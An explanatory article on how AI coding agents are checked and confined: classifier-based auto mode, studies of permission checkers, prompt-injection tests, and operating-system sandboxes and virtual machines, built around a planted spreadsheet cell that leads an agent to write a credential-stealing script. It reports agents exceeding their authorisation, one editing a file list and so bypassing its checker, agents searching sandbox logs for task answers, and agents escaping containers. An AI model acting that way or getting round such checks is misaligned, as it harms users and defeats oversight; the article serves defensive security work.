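Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how actions are checked before they run. Reading and searching files need no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which is a language model with instructions about what to block. It first makes a quick decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the result is to block, it reasons about the action before making a final decision. When it refuses an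 action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the results of commands, where planted text tends to be. In the spreadsheet example, the classifier would not see the malicious cell, but it would see that the user asked for a chart and that the script sends a credentials file to an unknown address. That should be enough for it to block the script.

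In Anthropic's original tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. It caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. That figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

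In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier noticed the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, it recognised that a command would overwrite a project's history, but took the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as permission. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement on having no checks, but arguably worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

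Few people seem to check each command carefully. In the later study, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they blocked only six of the commands that the classifier let through. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding an inattentive person to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

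### When the user's request is vague

Auto mode does much worse when the request doesn't make clear what the agent may change. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Measuring the Permission Gate* on 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files, where things the agent was allowed to change were next to things it wasn't. The agent attempted 142 actions that exceeded its permission, and auto mode did not stop 115 of them (81%).

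Of those 115 actions, 51 were file edits that the classifier never checked. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them, bypassing the check without trying to. The classifier let through 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's because they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks.

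In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope, and barely distinguished them from permitted actions. Codex's checker, for example, blocked 7% of the actions that exceeded the scope and 10% of those that stayed within it.

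Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. A checker has only the text, so it couldn't tell which files the user meant, as a user at the keyboard could.

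Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request to specify what the agent was allowed to change, then had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
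| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

One sentence produced this large improvement. When the agents redid the tasks from the start with that sentence in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This suggests that a vague request is often a bigger problem than a weak checker, which would explain why a stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses did fall with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

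Some of the remaining errors are harder to fix. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and a checker that doesn't read the results of earlier commands can't tell whose job it is. Letting it read those results would help, but would also expose it to planted text. In one run, Codex's checker made a different kind of error, approving 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged them minor or easy to undo.

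The answers also vary from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's default checker the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times with the original requests, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. They took their scope sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will rarely be so precise. They also did not test checkers against an attacker trying to fool them.

### Auto-review and planted instructions

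Codex's equivalent of auto mode, auto-review, works alongside a sandbox. A second agent judges only actions that need to go beyond the sandbox's limits. In tests on artificial cases, Trębacz and colleagues found that the second agent refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in the main attack categories. However, researchers have got harmful commands past checkers of this kind, and OpenAI does not expect such checkers to provide firm guarantees.

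Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July 2026, using 72 prompt injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence for the checker because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. Even with auto mode off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models.

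The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about checking. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access to the machine and 5.83% of the time with auto-review. The sandbox, rather than the reviewer, may have caused some of that reduction. OpenAI also released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### What the checks are good for

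A sandbox can't prevent mistakes that fall within the agent's permissions. If the agent needs permission to delete files in its workspace, it can also delete the wrong ones. A second model that checks each command may catch such mistakes, which is probably the best reason to use one. In one case at Anthropic, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing information and tried to use a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt because the role didn't match the request. Limiting access to files and network addresses might not have helped, because creating roles was part of the task.

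Human approval makes the most sense for rare decisions with serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live production systems. Fixed rules are useful for blocking actions that nobody should ever need, and they stop many accidents and crude attacks with almost no effort. NVIDIA sees lists of permitted and banned commands as a backup in case the sandbox is set up incorrectly.

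Checks also work better when there are fewer commands to check. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review examined the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, turning on auto-review changes who approves requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, but not the boundary itself. If the reviewer wrongly approves one of the 720 requests, the command runs with access that the sandbox would have denied. The other 9,280 commands never reach the reviewer, so any harmful one among them can do whatever the sandbox allows.

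## How the operating system confines a running command

A sandbox like the one Codex uses runs a command without analyzing what it means. The kernel allows or denies each request the command makes.

A running program can do arithmetic and rearrange its own memory without help, but to read the disk or use the network it needs a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A script that assembles the name of a forbidden function while it runs may get past a word filter. To steal a credentials file, it still has to make a system call to open it, and the kernel receives the same request that a plainly written script would make.

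The kernel can stop a script from opening a forbidden file by denying the request when the script makes it. This requires no prediction of what the script will do, so Rice's theorem, which limits what anyone can predict about a program in advance, is not an obstacle. Anthropic describes the boundary as holding "regardless of what the model chose to run". But the kernel has no information about what the user wants, so it can't catch a mistake that the rules permit.

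### Confinement in the 1970s

The problem of confining a program is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to any other program except its caller. He was concerned that a service handling a customer's data might leak it. Forbidding the service to call other programs would be impractical, so the note requires that any untrusted program it calls be confined in the same way. The note also describes covert channels, which ordinary file and network rules don't address. For example, a program can signal to an outsider by changing how busy the machine is.

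Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program can't release it. The sales analyst needs something close to this when running a script that a model wrote.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles. One is least privilege, which means that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. An agent without a sandbox falls far short of this, since a script for drawing a chart gets all of the analyst's access. Another principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object.

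The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", which credits the principle to E. Glaser in 1965, argues that it makes mistakes in the rules easier to detect. If a list of permissions lacks an entry, something legitimate stops working and people soon notice, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed for years because everything still works.

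### One command, step by step

Suppose the analyst turns on a sandbox before asking for the chart. The model writes its script as before, but the agent program sets the rules before running anything. In Codex, the user chooses a policy such as "workspace-write". Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) explains that a separate component for each operating system translates the policy into restrictions the system can enforce.

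On macOS and Linux, the agent program runs the script through a small launcher, which sets up the limits and then starts the script under them. The launcher sets the limits first because a process generally keeps access to any file it has already opened, so a later limit might not block that access.

When the script runs, the kernel allows Python to read its own library files. It also allows the script to open the spreadsheet and create an image in the workspace. If the script tries to write to a file elsewhere in the analyst's home folder, the kernel returns an error such as "Operation not permitted". This usually blocks only that request. The script may crash, or it may ignore the error and continue with the chart.

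A script can also start other programs, which is how a harmless-looking command could get around a command checker. It can't get around the operating system's limits this way, because each new process inherits the limits of the process that started it. The kernel thus enforces Lampson's rule about calling other programs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives git, package managers and test runners as examples of programs that inherit these limits, so code hidden in a test file gets no extra access.

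The model sees any error messages, but it may not understand why a command failed. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes this problem in Cursor, an AI code editor. Its agent kept retrying the same command without asking for more access. Cursor changed the error reports to show which limit caused the failure, and the agent recovered much better.

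### Seatbelt on macOS

Cursor chose Seatbelt, a sandboxing system built into macOS, to confine commands on a Mac after considering three alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program the agent might run, so a program the agent had written or altered could have inherited the trust that macOS gives to Cursor. Containers could run only Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

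An agent program uses Seatbelt by starting a command with a profile, a short text that lists which operations to permit or refuse. A profile can cover reading, writing, network connections and other system calls, and it can match files by patterns in their paths. Cursor generates a new profile from the user's and administrator's settings and a list of files the user wants the agent to ignore.

Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, which means it advises developers not to rely on it, but Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all do. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* points out that Chrome and Apple's own system applications also depend on Seatbelt, so Apple would have trouble removing it without offering a replacement.

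### Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Linux has several separate mechanisms, and the makers of each agent combine them differently.

Bubblewrap confines a command with namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of resources such as the disk and the network. Codex uses bubblewrap to make the entire disk read-only to the command, then places a writable view of the workspace on top. A command that tries to write anywhere else gets the same error it would get from a physically write-protected disk. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap to put each command in a network namespace with no outside connection, so any attempt to connect directly fails.

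A process uses Landlock to give up some of its own rights to files and folders before the untrusted command starts, without changing its view of the disk. The kernel then enforces these limits on the process and its children.

Seccomp can filter system calls by type and by simple numerical inputs. An agent program can use it to block whole categories of request, such as opening certain kinds of connection. But it is poorly suited to restricting access to particular files. To open a file, a program gives the kernel the memory address of the file's name, and a seccomp filter can read the address but not the name. The filter therefore can't distinguish a request for a spreadsheet from one for a credentials file.

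Codex uses bubblewrap with seccomp by default. Cursor uses Landlock for files and seccomp for unsafe system calls. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. A command that can reach the Unix socket of Docker, a program for running containers, can effectively take control of the host.

The protection is more complete on some systems than on others. Seatbelt checks each write against its patterns as the write happens, so a rule also covers files that didn't exist when the command began. Anthropic warns that the Linux version of its separate sandbox runtime, which can enclose the whole agent, lists the files to protect only once, at launch. If the agent later downloads another project, the list doesn't cover the sensitive files inside it. Cursor's Linux sandbox also has to find every ignored file and cover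 it with an unreadable copy, which is the slowest part of its setup.

A command confined by Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock or seccomp still shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, so a serious kernel flaw could defeat any of them.

### Restricted accounts on Windows

Windows had no ready-made equivalent when OpenAI brought Codex to it. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen) describes the options OpenAI rejected. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits an application whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run almost anything. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, offers stronger isolation but would have cut Codex off from the user's files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. OpenAI also considered marking the workspace as a low-trust area, but that would have let every low-trust process on the machine write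 there.

OpenAI's first working version gave the sandbox its own identity in the Windows permission system. Codex started each command with a restricted token, which is a record of a process's identity and rights. With this token, Windows allowed a write only if the user had permission and so did at least one identity on a short list that included the sandbox's. Codex gave the sandbox identity permission to write in the workspace, except in a few protected folders.

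The network limits were much weaker. Codex couldn't add firewall rules without administrator rights, which OpenAI wanted to avoid requesting. So it directed common tools to a dead address through environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. Git and package installers failed as intended, but any program that ignored the variables could open a connection directly. Wiesen called this protection "advisory" and judged it too risky. Saltzer and Schroeder had similarly argued in 1975 that a mechanism people can deliberately bypass may prevent mistakes but has little value as protection.

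The current version asks for administrator rights during setup. It creates two extra Windows accounts for running commands and has the firewall block all outgoing connections from one of them. Previously, the agent's commands ran under the user's own account, so a firewall rule for that account would have cut off the user as well. Codex's settings still offer the version that doesn't need administrator rights, so not every Windows user has the stronger protection.

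Claude Code also sets environment variables that direct its commands' network traffic to a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks where each connection is going. But on macOS and Linux the operating system blocks direct connections, so a program that ignores the variables fails to connect.

Microsoft has since begun to fill the gap in Windows itself. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers in June. Developers declare what an agent's code may access, and Windows enforces those limits while the code runs. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has adopted the version that confines individual processes, and OpenAI is exploring the system for Codex. According to Holmwood's *MXC Internals* (2026), no operating system vendor had previously offered a native solution for agents.

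### Which files a command may write and read

Sandboxes usually let a command change files only in the workspace and a temporary folder, because many files in a home folder affect what happens later. For example, a script that can edit the terminal's startup file can add code that runs long after the script has finished, outside the sandbox and with all of the user's access. NVIDIA therefore counts blocking writes outside the workspace among its mandatory controls, along with limits on the network. It also wants agent configuration files protected everywhere, including in the workspace.

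The defaults for reading are much looser. Even with its sandbox on, Claude Code lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Codex can also read files almost anywhere by default. This is partly because ordinary tools need to read libraries, settings and other programs from all over the disk. When OpenAI moved Codex's commands to separate Windows accounts, it had to give those accounts read access to the user's profile folder so that routine commands would work.

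Users of both agents can make specific files unreadable. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so each user or administrator has to supply one. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against this kind of rule, which leaves every unlisted file readable. If the analyst blocks the folder that holds the cloud keys but forgets another file containing a database password, every command will run normally and nothing will reveal the omission.

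Claude Code also has a setting that blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places where people keep files, except for the working folders and a few others. This setting follows the fail-safe principle much more closely. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't list it as mandatory, which is reasonable if the network limits are strict. But if those limits fail, anything a command can read may leak.

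### Following a path before checking it

A rule about a folder works only if the system checks where a path leads. A folder can contain a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to a file or folder somewhere else. Suppose the analyst's workspace is called "sales" and contains a link called "archive" to the home folder. A check of only the path's text would approve anything beginning with "sales/archive", because it appears to be inside the workspace. The kernel would then follow the link and open a file outside the workspace.

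The software therefore has to follow any links before checking the destination. Anthropic gives this advice based on its work on Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that can access folders the user chooses. The right order is easier to achieve when the kernel enforces the rules, because it has to find the actual file before opening it.

On a Mac, the temporary folder /tmp is a link to /private/tmp. Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so a rule that permits writing there has to name /private/tmp. Codex handles a similar case when it protects a project's version history. Normally ".git" is a folder, but it can also be a small file that points to a folder elsewhere. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex then makes both the file and the folder read-only.

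### The spreadsheet under four settings

The example of the supplier's spreadsheet shows why a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Suppose the model has read the planted cell and written the harmful script, and the workspace is a folder that contains the spreadsheet and other sales files. File limits let commands write only in the workspace and prevent them from reading the cloud credentials. Network limits block outgoing connections.

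With no limits, the script steals the credentials, as before. It could also edit the terminal's startup file so that more code runs the next day.

If the sandbox limits only file access, the kernel blocks the script from opening the credentials file, but the script can still send out anything it can read, including the sales figures. NVIDIA notes that developers often keep access tokens in the workspace itself, and the script could send those too.

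If the sandbox limits only network access, the script can read the cloud keys but can't connect to the attacker's server. It can still add a few lines to the startup file. When the analyst next opens a terminal, those lines run outside the sandbox and send the keys. Anthropic warns that without file limits, a compromised agent can tamper with the system to regain network access.

With both limits on, the kernel blocks the script from reading the credentials, changing the startup file or opening the connection. The script can still read, change or delete the sales files.

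| Limits | Cloud keys | Sales figures | Files outside the workspace | Files in the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stolen | Can be stolen | Can be changed | Can be changed or deleted |
| Files only | Safe | Can be stolen | Safe from changes | Can be changed or deleted |
| Network only | Readable, and can be stolen later through a changed startup file | Can be stolen later in the same way | Can be changed | Can be changed or deleted |
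| Files and network | Safe | Can't be sent out by the script | Safe from changes | Can be changed or deleted |

The last column is the same in every row because the agent must change workspace files to do its job. The script could alter the figures in the chart, delete the spreadsheet or leave behind another script for the analyst to run later, outside the sandbox. Backups and version control help with this. For a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, and OpenAI advises users to save their work in small steps and review the agent's changes.

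The bottom row also assumes that someone has blocked access to the credentials. Under Claude Code's default rules for sandboxed commands, the script could read the keys, and only the network limits would stop it from sending them. If the script printed the keys, they would go to the company that runs the model as part of the command's output, because, as Anthropic points out, a sandbox doesn't change what the agent sends to the model. The attacker still wouldn't have the keys, but the keys would be in the agent's context, where a later compromised step could try to pass them on through a tool outside the sandbox.

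### Fewer prompts and some broken tools

Users have less need to approve each command individually when the operating system limits what commands can do. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

This figure measures interruptions, not security. A sandbox that permitted everything could eliminate every prompt. Claude Code has two sandbox modes with identical file and network limits. In one, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, while in the other they all go through the usual approval process. Switching modes can therefore greatly change the number of prompts without changing what a command can reach.

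Cursor found that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. Anthropic's 84% and Cursor's 40% come from different products with different rules about when to ask, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better. Fewer prompts could help security indirectly by making people less likely to approve them out of habit, but neither figure measures whether people became more careful.

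Sandboxes also break some tools. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from inside it, even to a server that the user has allowed. Cursor found that even basic build and test commands often need access that nobody expected. A user can tell Claude Code to run such a command outside the sandbox, but the command then has the user's full access. If allowing one extra folder or address is enough to make the command work, that is safer.

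### Default settings in three agents

A sandbox protects only people who have it switched on, and the defaults differ considerably between Claude Code, Codex and Zed (a code editor with a built-in agent).

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder, except protected files | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected folders | Project folders, except .git |
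| Network access for sandboxed commands | No sites allowed at first; new ones need approval | Off | Off |
| Sandbox on Windows without the built-in Linux system | No | Yes | No |

All three let users widen these limits. The most important difference is in the first row. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, so a new user typically gets a second model that checks commands but no operating system limits on the commands it approves. Codex applies the limits first, and a person or a second model considers requests to go beyond them. Codex's arrangement is safer for commands that nobody has reviewed carefully.

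Even with the sandbox turned on, Claude Code runs commands without it by default if the sandbox can't start. This can happen on Linux because Bubblewrap doesn't come with every system, and the default security policy in recent versions of Ubuntu prevents it from creating the namespaces it needs. Administrators who require a sandbox can change a setting so that Claude Code doesn't start without one.

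## Containers, virtual machines and other kinds of isolation

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock all rely on the kernel that the sandboxed code shares with the rest of the machine. Other kinds of isolation put a layer between the code and that kernel. One way to compare them is by what would have to fail before the code could reach the host, the machine the sandbox runs on. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a study of three such systems, describes a spectrum along which more of the operating system's work moves from the host's kernel into an isolated environment.

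The question covers only access that the sandbox is meant to block. If a user shares their home folder with a virtual machine, code inside the machine can read that folder without bypassing the isolation.

### Restricted interpreters and WebAssembly

A restricted Python interpreter runs the model's code inside the application, so if the restrictions miss one way to call a forbidden function, the code can do anything the application can.

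Some language engines, such as Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, can isolate several programs from each other within one process. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, considered this approach for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running many customers' code on shared machines. However, programs that share a process are harder to protect from attacks such as Spectre, which infer secret data from side effects in the processor. Lambda customers also upload ordinary Linux programs, which a language engine can't run. Coding agents need such programs too, including a shell, compilers and test runners.

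WebAssembly is an instruction format that many programming languages can be compiled to. A WebAssembly program works in its own block of memory and can call only the functions that its runtime provides. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* uses this in an application that draws charts, with Pyodide, a version of the standard Python interpreter that runs in a browser. The application's server puts the model's code into a web page, and when the page opens, the code runs in the user's browser rather than on the server.

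To reach the user's files, harmful code would have to break out of the WebAssembly runtime and then out of the browser's sandbox. The code never runs on the server, so it has no direct route to the server or to other users.

Pyodide's main drawback is that it limits what the code can do. It can install many Python packages, including many partly written in C, but not all, and it doesn't provide a normal Linux system. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an attack fails because a package it needs happens to be missing, which can't be relied on as protection. NVIDIA describes the approach as lighter than containers or virtual machines but gives no measurements. It would suit the sales analyst's chart much better than a large programming project.

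### Containers

A container is a group of ordinary processes with their own view of the machine's files, network and other processes. Docker builds one from namespaces, limits on memory and processor time, and a seccomp filter. The container starts from an image, a package of all the files its programs need, so it can run almost any Linux software.

Containers are fast because the code inside them still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel. In *The True Cost of Containing*, Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that creating and destroying a Docker container took 1.014 seconds, and that a simple system call took 32% longer inside the container than outside.

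Containers' direct connection to the host's kernel is also their weakness, because the isolation breaks if that kernel alone fails. Linux had 319 system calls, any of which might contain a bug. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all. A stricter seccomp filter blocks more calls but also breaks more software. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224 different calls, whereas a trivial program needs 15.

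An agent can trigger a kernel bug by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents. One agent used grep, a standard search tool, to search every file it could see. Reading one of them, an obscure file that the kernel provides, set off a bug that crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops every container that shares the kernel.

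DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so code that escapes from a container is still inside a virtual machine. Lambda originally did something similar, using containers to separate a customer's programs from each other and virtual machines to separate customers.

### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program. When code in the sandbox makes a system call, the Sentry intercepts it and does as much of the work as it can itself.

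The 2019 version of gVisor that Young and colleagues studied supported 211 of the 319 system calls, and the Sentry needed only 55 of the host's calls to provide them. A seccomp filter blocked the Sentry from making any others. The 55 didn't include the usual call for opening a file, which attackers had often exploited, so a separate helper process called the Gofer opened permitted files and passed them to the Sentry.

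Code that takes over the Sentry therefore controls a process that can do very little. To get further, it needs a second flaw, either in the Gofer or in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry can still call. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a plain container but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of full virtualisation.

In 2019, creating and destroying a gVisor container took 1.117 seconds, about 10% longer than with Docker. Once the container was running, the slowdown depended on what the code did. Simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in a Docker container. Opening and closing a file outside the Sentry took 518 microseconds instead of 2.4, or 216 times as long. Python opens many files when it loads a package, so packages usually loaded two to four times more slowly. Storing the packages in the Sentry's own memory cut the loading time by 40% to 70%.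 A script that mainly does arithmetic makes few system calls and should slow down much less.

Newer figures are incomplete. According to a post on gVisor's website (2021), intercepting a call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a call made without gVisor. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced a faster method of interception. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product, measured start-up times of 0.68 seconds for gVisor and 0.57 for Docker. gVisor can also save a running sandbox and restore it later. In *Blink and it's back*, Chen, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) restored a sandbox with 2 GiB of data in 939 milliseconds from disk, and in 71 milliseconds when the saved files were already in memory.

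Because the Sentry imitates Linux, some software doesn't work properly on it. *Sandlock* (2026) mentions trouble with build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. But gVisor doesn't need the processor's virtualisation features, so it can run inside a rented virtual machine. gVisor's developers (2026) say this is one reason the Chinese company Tencent chose it for training agents. Small virtual machines would have required physical servers, which cost more.

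### Firecracker and other small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. A program on the host called the virtual machine monitor gives the virtual machine a virtual disk and network card. Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon built for Lambda and released in 2018, runs very small virtual machines called microVMs.

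Amazon designed Firecracker on the assumption that harmful code already controls the guest kernel. To reach the host, the code must exploit a flaw in the monitor, in KVM (the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines) or in the processor. Amazon made the monitor small to reduce the chance of such a flaw. The monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a widely used general-purpose monitor. It emulates only a few simple devices and gives the guest a virtual disk rather than direct access to the host's file system, which is much more complicated.

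The monitor also runs in its own sandbox, called the jailer, which permits only 24 system calls plus a list of device commands. Code that took over the monitor would still have to escape the jailer. A flaw in KVM could be more serious, because KVM is part of the host's kernel and runs outside the jailer.

Agache and colleagues report that a microVM starts running application code within 125 milliseconds and that the monitor uses about 3 MB of memory. Disk and network access were much slower than on the bare machine. The hardware could do more than 340,000 small reads a second, compared with about 13,000 in a microVM, and network speed fell from about 44 gigabits a second to about 15. Amazon found this adequate for Lambda and expected to improve it.

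*Goldilocks Isolation* reports a much longer start-up time for Firecracker, 2.4 seconds, because it measured everything up to a working container, whereas Amazon timed only the boot of a minimal system. Kata Containers, which also runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine, took 1.9 seconds. The research system *Nanvix* (2026) reportedly starts 6 to 11 times faster than gVisor and a similar system, so these times may come down.

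The 3 MB also excludes things such as the memory that each guest kernel uses. Huang and colleagues have run at least 3,200 containers on one of DeepSeek's servers, but only 800 microVMs. Neither figure is a hard limit. Part of the difference arose because the host and each guest kept separate copies of the same files in memory. When the microVMs shared one copy, peak memory use fell by 40.2%.

Amazon found no software that failed in a microVM, apart from programs that needed particular hardware. Developers who use microVMs on their own computers have more trouble. *SideKernel* (2026) tested what a coding agent can do inside five microVM sandboxes for Macs. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19 of the 23 tests, while the other three passed 12. The paper warns against generalising from these tests, and some of the products were built for other purposes. Still, the results suggest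 that compatibility depends as much on how well a product connects the virtual machine to the user's tools as on virtualisation itself.

### Full virtual machines

A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer. QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices, including USB, video and sound, so it can run operating systems that Firecracker can't, such as Windows. DeepSeek uses QEMU for Android and for programs with demanding graphics.

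As with Firecracker, the code can reach the host only if the monitor, the host's virtualisation software or the processor fails. But a full monitor has far more code that could contain a flaw. Users can also sandbox the monitor, but QEMU may need up to 270 different system calls, so its filter can't be nearly as strict as Firecracker's.

In Amazon's tests, QEMU used about 131 MB of memory for each virtual machine, on top of the memory it gave the guest. A stripped-down Linux system took roughly twice as long to boot in QEMU as in a Firecracker monitor that was already set up. Using the standard Ubuntu kernel instead added 900 milliseconds. A typical virtual machine takes seconds to start.

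Virtual machines can fail to start. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, and Anthropic found that any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic has since moved part of the agent outside the virtual machine.

None of these barriers is perfect. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Airlock* that agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines. Sandboxes on one server also share a processor, so one program may be able to infer another's secrets from timing, much as Lampson feared in 1973. Amazon turned off a processor feature called hyperthreading on its Firecracker servers partly for this reason.

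### A new environment for every session

Claude can write and run code during an ordinary chat on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. The code runs in a gVisor container on isolated servers, not on the user's computer, and its files last only for that session.

If the sales analyst uploads the supplier's spreadsheet there instead of using an agent on the laptop, the planted cell might still fool the model, and the model might write a script that looks for cloud credentials. But the script can't find the analyst's credentials, because they are on the laptop. It could still draw a misleading chart or damage the uploaded copy of the spreadsheet. It would have to get past gVisor and the barriers around Anthropic's servers to reach another customer's data.

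Anthropic designed this system mainly to protect its own servers and isolate customers from each other. Before launch, its security reviews concentrated on network settings, how internal services identify each other, and the software that manages the containers. These parts were new, whereas skilled attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp for years. In practice, the software around an isolation barrier may therefore fail before the barrier does.

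Discarding the container limits how much an attacker can find. NVIDIA points out that an environment that stays in use accumulates passwords, code from earlier projects and half-finished scripts, and an attacker who takes control of the agent gets all of it. The agent may also search for leftover data on its own. In DeepSeek's training runs, agents searched log files in their sandboxes for the answers to their tasks.

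Discarding the environment removes lingering changes. If a harmful script adds a line to the terminal's startup file in a container, the line disappears with the container. However, this can't bring back data that the script has already sent out or clean a file that the user has downloaded.

The container doesn't keep files between sessions, so the analyst has to upload the spreadsheet each time and save the chart before the session ends. Code in the container also can't open other files on the laptop or use the programs there. These limits matter little for one chart, but they would be a serious obstacle on a software project that lasts for months.

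Some systems compromise by reusing an environment for a limited time. NVIDIA suggests rebuilding a virtual machine on a schedule, such as once a week, but a hidden change could then do harm for up to a week. Lambda keeps a microVM for at most 12 hours and uses it for only one customer's function, but data from one run can remain for the next.

Google Cloud offers snapshots, which let a sandbox start from a prepared state instead of repeating its setup. A snapshot taken before the agent reads anything untrusted gives every session the same clean start. One taken at the end of a session preserves the user's work, along with anything an attacker has added.

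### What security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine to isolate it from the rest of the computer, and EDR software outside the virtual machine can detect only a single process, not the programs running inside.

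Administrators can retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A security team might learn from a log that a script misbehaved days earlier, when endpoint detection and response (EDR) software could perhaps have stopped it. Companies whose rules require them to monitor every computer may not be able to accept this.

Programs running inside a virtual machine are generally hard to monitor from the host. On a Firecracker server, for example, the standard Linux command for listing processes shows each microVM but not the programs inside it. An ordinary Linux container is easier to monitor because its processes run on the host's kernel, where security software can observe them. A company may therefore have to choose between stronger isolation and easier monitoring, or install monitoring tools inside the virtual machine,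 where harmful code might tamper with them.

### Is the overhead small compared with model calls?

NVIDIA recommends virtualisation for agents and argues that its overhead is often modest compared with that of calling the language model. Whether the overhead is modest depends mostly on how often the agent program starts a new virtual machine.

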